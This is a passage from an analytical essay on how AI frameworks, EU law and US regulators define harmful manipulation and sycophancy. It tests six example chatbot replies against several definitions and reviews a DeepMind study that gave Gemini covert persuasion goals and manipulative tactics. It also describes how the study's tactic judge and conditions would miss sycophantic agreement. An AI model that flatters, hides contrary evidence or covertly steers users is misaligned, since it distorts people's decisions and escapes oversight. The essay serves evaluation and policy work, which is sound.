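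In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", one of the four systemic risks it covers. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet Californian and EU rules. It describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI has set capability tiers for the other three risks but not for this one, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. It still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The word "strategic" suggests that someone is planning the manipulation, and a monitor looking for coordinated campaigns would have no reason to flag one worried employee's conversation.

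### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety policy in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory "critical capability level". A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected.

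That wording does not require an assigned position. A chatbot that hardened thousands of people's suspicions about their families or employers would be changing their beliefs, and probably their behaviour. The wording also covers the course of the interactions rather than single messages, so it suits a delusional spiral better than most tests do.

However, Google lists the threshold under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. There is no threat actor when the office worker asks about her manager and gets reply 3. The classification also affects how Google judges the remaining risk once a model reaches a threshold. For its thresholds on AI research and on models that might escape human control, Google takes account of the model's propensities. For misuse, it considers factors such as the strength of its safeguards, who will have access, what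 other public models can do, and past incidents. This makes sense when the danger comes from a person who already has a plan, because the model's own propensities then matter little, but in sycophancy those propensities are the problem.

### "The objective, or the effect"

European law goes a little further towards covering influence that nobody planned. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 draft of the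 Act that already covered either objective or effect.

Suppose the office worker believes reply 5, accuses her manager of building a file, and loses her job. Her decision was poorly informed, and she probably wouldn't have made it without the chatbot. That effect could satisfy the article even though nobody intended it. But the technique must also have been subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and the word "purposefully" partly restores the intent requirement that "or the effect" removes.

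The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 soften this by accepting that a system can use manipulative techniques its provider didn't intend, for example because it learned them during training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues had produced that kind of behaviour with their simulated users. The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Replies 3 to 5 could therefore fall under Article 5 if they led to serious harm, though a court would still have to decide whether a show of certainty is a manipulative technique. Reply 2 seems unlikely to fall under it.

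In December 2025, dozens of US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned that these might break state law. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and a procedure for notifying users who had received harmful outputs. Their complaint applies whether or not anyone chose a conclusion for the user, and whether or not agreement counts as persuasion. However, the letter is not a statute, and the companies would still need a way to decide when agreement becomes sycophantic.

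### A definition that includes reinforcement

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat persuasion as a broad category that contains both rational persuasion and manipulation. To count as either, output must be likely to "shape, reinforce, or change" what users believe, prefer or do. These are Gerald Miller's three kinds of persuasion, so the definition includes reinforcement. The researchers mention the speaker's intent when they review earlier work on rational persuasion, but in their own definitions they consider only the output's likely effect.

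Rational persuasion and manipulation differ in how the output convinces people. Rational persuasion gives them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The researchers also distinguish outcome harm, such as a lost job, from process harm, such as being misled while deciding. They think manipulation always involves some process harm, whereas rational persuasion involves none but can still lead to outcome harm.

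They then sort the features that make a model persuasive into six groups and rank the groups by risk of process harm. Several of the groups include sycophantic behaviour.

| What the chatbot does | Where El-Sayed and colleagues put it | Risk | Closest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user whatever the truth | Trust and rapport | Intermediate | 2 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | 3 |
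| Leaves out relevant facts | Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | 4 |
| Exaggerates or invents dangers | Manipulative strategies | Higher | 5 |
| Adapts what it presents to the user's views | Personalisation | Lower | 2 and 4 |

The last row is awkward. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns that a user doubts human-caused climate change, shows them less evidence against that view, and so may amplify it. This example falls in the group they rank as least risky, on the grounds that fitting an argument to a person's interests needn't harm anyone's reasoning, as when someone recommends the train to a traveller in a hurry by mentioning its speed. But choosing reasons that matter to someone is different from hiding the reasons against what they believe. The researchers say their ordering isn't an exact science, and it seems wrong to rank hiding contrary evidence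 this low.

### Testing the definition on 10,101 people

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents a DeepMind study as a way to measure this kind of influence. The full paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated a policy or supplement, or split an imaginary sum between two funds, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the choice in one of three ways and answered again.

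In both AI conditions, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the explicit-steering condition, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it no tactics and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided flip cards instead of using an AI, so the study measures how much more a conversation moves people than slanted reading does, not how far either moves them compared with balanced information.

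The researchers counted strengthening separately from changing sides. A person who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal counted as strengthened if they moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. For example, someone who began at 40, slightly opposed to a policy, and talked to a model that also opposed it would have to finish at 20 or below. The table gives the share of neutral or already leaning people who counted as strengthened, calculated from the paper's counts.

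| Subject | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a side | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Investments | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health supplements | 59% | 50% | 58% |

Among people who started on the other side, the AI given only a side to argue won over 46% on policy (31% for the cards) and 62% on investments (35% for the cards). On health it did no better than the cards, perhaps because those cards included supposed user reviews and were unusually convincing, or because the model's safety training made it stilted. The AI also made people more willing to sign petitions and stake bonus money on their investments.

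Telling the model to manipulate greatly changed what it wrote but made little difference to these results outside health. An automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's messages under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change and maligning others with more, but the tactics may not have caused these differences. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. The judge agreed with experts on clear examples, but its accuracy against human labels fell to 57% on harder ones.

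### Would any condition register a model that only agrees?

None of the experiment's three conditions would catch sycophantic validation, because two gave the model a side to argue and the third had no model. A participant who became surer of her existing view would count as strengthened if the model happened to be arguing for her side, but no condition tests a chatbot that takes her side because it is hers. So although El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is reinforcement-based, the test built on it is goal-based.

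The list of tactics wouldn't catch such a model either. The list doesn't include flattery, agreement or selection of facts, so it would miss replies 2 and 4. It might catch reply 5, which exaggerates the danger the manager poses and blames the manager without sufficient justification, because both tactics are on the list.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which another language model played the participant. In some of these, the researchers told the chatbot only to help the user reach a decision, and the judge found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of the chatbot's messages. But simulated users have no beliefs to measure, and the judge was looking for the same eight tactics, so the chatbot could have agreed with everything these users said without raising that figure.

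Filling the gap looks fairly easy. The researchers could add a group of real people who talk to a chatbot that has no side to argue, and count how many move at least halfway from their starting position to the nearer end of the scale. They would have to score movement towards the side each person started on, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average. They would also want a group that read balanced material, to show how much of the strengthening the evidence could justify. People who started at exactly 50 would need separate treatment, since they have no side for a sycophant to take.

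Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" to mean how often the model used manipulative tactics, including when nobody had told it to use any. This is a tendency only in a limited sense, because the researchers had still told the model what to argue for. It provides little evidence of whether the model would take a side and argue for it without being asked.

### The six replies against four tests

The table applies four possible tests to the chatbot's replies to the office worker. The first three columns use the goal-based definition, the reinforcement-based definition, and the definition of manipulation as influence that subverts a person's reasoning. The fourth tests whether, if the chatbot continued in the same style all evening, she would end up more certain than an honest adviser would have left her.

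| Reply | Goal-based | Reinforcement-based | Manipulation | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sympathy | No | Not normally | No | Yes, if it never goes further |
| 2. Bare agreement | No | Only if she becomes surer | Doubtful | Probably |
| 3. Certainty | Disputed | Yes, if she believes it | Probably | Probably |
| 4. Selected facts | No | Probably | Probably | Very probably |
| 5. The file and the lawyer | Disputed | Yes, if she accepts them | Probably | Very probably |
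| 6. The recruitment firm | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it hides | Depends on the belief measured |

Reply 1 passes three tests but can fail the fourth. If the chatbot offers only sympathy for hours, it never mentions the pay rise, which an honest adviser would have used to lower her confidence. This isn't persuasion under any theory of persuasion, and a regulator might not want to count it. Sympathy may also raise her confidence if she takes it as a judgement on her manager, which is why the entry in the second column is "not normally".

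Reply 2 is doubtful as manipulation because it contains so little. One could argue that "I think you're right" is misleading, since it implies that the chatbot has read the emails and formed a judgement when it would have agreed with anything. But a friend who says "you're right" without really listening does the same, and few people would call that manipulation. The fourth test doesn't depend on whether the reply is manipulation, because repeated agreement leaves her too sure even if it only keeps her where she began.

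For reply 3, the dispute in the first column is over whether certainty, regardless of its subject, can be a conclusion somebody chose. The third column is easier because she wanted to know how sure to be, and the chatbot answered with confidence the emails don't support. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably treat this as false authority. The entry is "probably" because she could discount the tone as a habit of chatbots, and then her reasoning would not be affected.

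Reply 4 does not meet El-Sayed and colleagues' standard for rational persuasion, which requires relevant facts and sound reasons. A defender could call it rational persuasion because both facts are true and give her evidence, but two cancelled meetings are not a sound reason when the whole team's meetings are going too. The chatbot had those emails. The cell is not a plain "yes" because she has read them as well, so she has a better chance of noticing the omission than someone who relies on the chatbot for all the facts.

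A single exchange isn't enough to fill in the first column for reply 5, because the answer depends on whether the chatbot would stop mentioning the lawyer if she objected. The answer in the manipulation column depends on the file, for which there is no evidence, rather than on the lawyer, whom a careful adviser might also mention.

Reply 6 counts under the reinforcement-based definition because that definition adds cases to the goal-based one and removes none. Whether it is manipulation depends partly on whether she knows who is running the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues say rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and their covertly steered chatbots hid their goals fairly well. People who discussed policy with the chatbot that was given a side but no tactics rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective. The last cell is contested for a different reason. The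 firm wants her to believe she should leave, which is not the belief she asked about. A researcher who measured only her suspicion of her manager could miss the whole effect.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The columns cover what kind of influence counts. Anyone setting a limit must also specify whether it applies to a model's capability, meaning what it can do when told to, or its propensity, meaning what it does unasked. People often confuse the kind of influence with this second distinction, perhaps because experiments on assigned positions nearly all test capability, while those on sycophancy mostly test propensity. The two are separate, and research has touched on all four combinations.

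| | Pushing a conclusion the user didn't bring | Strengthening what the user already believes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with debaters; both AI conditions in Akbulut and colleagues | The chatbots that Rathje and colleagues told to be sycophantic |
| Propensity | The small model in Buchan's tests that favoured books over movies for everyone | The default GPT-5.1 in Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment |

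The company thresholds mostly belong in the top left. A capability test can't simply be extended to the bottom right, because good capability tests deliberately exclude propensity. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI tries to measure everything an adversary could extract from a model by testing versions that almost never refuse. Had it tested persuasion that way in April 2025, the GPT-4o update and the version it replaced might well have scored the same. The two versions differed in how they responded to angry users, which a test that instructs the model to persuade would not measure.

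Reply 2 also takes almost no skill. A program that could only print "I think you're right" would produce it, so any limit on ability that excluded it would exclude every chatbot. Reply 4 takes more skill, because the chatbot must read the emails and find the two facts that suit her. A more capable model would presumably find better ones, so the same tendency to agree may do more damage as models improve.

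### Capping skill at assigned positions

A company could refuse to release any model that argues for assigned positions better than, say, a skilled human campaigner. This limit would catch reply 6 but not replies 2 and 3.

There is a good case for a limit that covers directed persuasion but not sycophancy. Someone who wants to swing an election needs many people to move the same way, and a chatbot with an assigned position can do this across millions of conversations. A sycophantic chatbot pushes some voters left and others right, which may make politics angrier but won't reliably deliver a result to anyone who pays for it. Directed persuasion can therefore do harm on a scale that makes it reckless to wait for evidence after release. Testing before release is also practical, because the tester knows which way people are supposed to move.

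The cap could also limit useful abilities. Skill at arguing for a conclusion is hard to separate from skill at explaining things, and Hackenburg and colleagues' AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, which also takes persuasive skill. And the cap wouldn't help people such as Allan Brooks, whose chatbot didn't need great persuasive skill to tell him he wasn't crazy.

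### Capping every rise in confidence

A limit could instead apply to a chatbot's effect on people. A company would measure how sure people are of their views before and after talking to the chatbot, and would have to act if they became much surer.

A cap on effects is attractive because nobody needs to identify a goal or establish what a chatbot intended. An employee whose confidence rises from 60% to 95% may make a complaint she would otherwise have held back, whether the idea was first hers or the chatbot's. If the complaint is baseless, it harms her manager as much as it would if a rival had paid for the conversation. The cap would also catch methods that nobody thought to include in a list of tactics.

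But a cap on confidence would also catch a maths teacher who confirms a correct proof, and a chatbot that rightly reassures a new parent that a baby's rash is harmless. Reassurance is often the most useful thing an adviser can give. The better a chatbot's evidence, the more confident its users should become, so a cap would penalise accuracy. Justified confidence is hard to separate out in practice, as DeepMind's investment results show. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI may have had such a strong effect there partly because talking helped people engage with the technical details. Some of the strengthening may therefore be learning, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

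Measuring confidence still seems worthwhile, because a large rise is a reason to read the conversations, even if it doesn't justify withdrawing the product.

### Forbidding unwarranted agreement

The attorneys general's approach suggests a rule on conduct. A chatbot should not agree with a user more, or with more certainty, than the evidence supports, and should not leave out what an honest adviser would mention. This rule would cover replies 2 to 5 whether or not any of them persuades her, but it would not cover the maths teacher.

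The rule is also easy to test without experimenting on people. An auditor can send a chatbot the office worker's emails twice, once with a suspicious message and once with a trusting one, and compare the answers. If it tells both users they are right, at least one answer is wrong. The developer can then change the behaviour directly, without making the model worse at explaining or arguing. If "agreement" includes the choice of evidence, the rule would also have helped in the number-rule experiment, where the default GPT-5.1 said nothing false but kept choosing examples that fitted people's guesses.

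It can be hard to decide what the evidence supports. The emails make it fairly simple in her case, but in most quarrels the chatbot hears one side and there are no emails. On moral and political questions, the auditor's own opinions could easily become the standard. A rule limited to consistency avoids this because it requires only that the answer not depend on which side the user is on. But a chatbot could pass by telling both women that the manager is plotting, or by answering every question with "it's hard to say". Developers under pressure to pass might also produce the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues saw when they told models to put accuracy first.

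A rule on agreement wouldn't catch reply 6, which doesn't agree with her about anything. A cap on directed persuasion and a ban on unwarranted agreement would catch different replies, and a company could adopt both without deciding which one is really about persuasion.

### Agreement now, persuasion later

Someone who holds the goal-based view and worries only about directed persuasion still has a reason to worry about agreement. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that trust and rapport can serve rational argument or manipulation equally well. A chatbot that has taken the office worker's side for a month may have won much of her trust by the time a recruitment firm pays for access to her. On this view, replies 2 to 4 aren't persuasion, but they build trust that can make reply 6 more effective.

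The earlier arithmetic gives an idea of how much such trust could matter. Five supporting messages take a user from 50% to 88% if she treats each as honest evidence, but only to 66% if she suspects that half of them would have come regardless of the truth. If a month of agreement removed that suspicion, the firm's five arguments would move her more than twice as far, even though the arguments themselves would be no better. A capability test would miss this effect because its participants are usually new to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, which is too few to build this kind of trust.

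The evidence for each half of this argument is uneven. Cheng and colleagues found that people put more trust in advisers who endorsed what they had done. But people may learn to discount a chatbot that always agrees, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful. In Velez and colleagues' study, voters had a month to get used to a chatbot before it began slipping in arguments, and it hardly persuaded them. But the chatbot hadn't been told to flatter them first, and its arguments were brief, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that familiarity leads to influence.

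A direct test would give one group an agreeable chatbot and another a neutral one for several weeks, then have both chatbots argue for the same assigned position. If the first group moved further toward that position, agreement would belong in any assessment of directed persuasion, as a risk factor if not as persuasion itself. King says DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. This experiment would need the same care, because researchers would be deliberately winning people's trust in order to use it.
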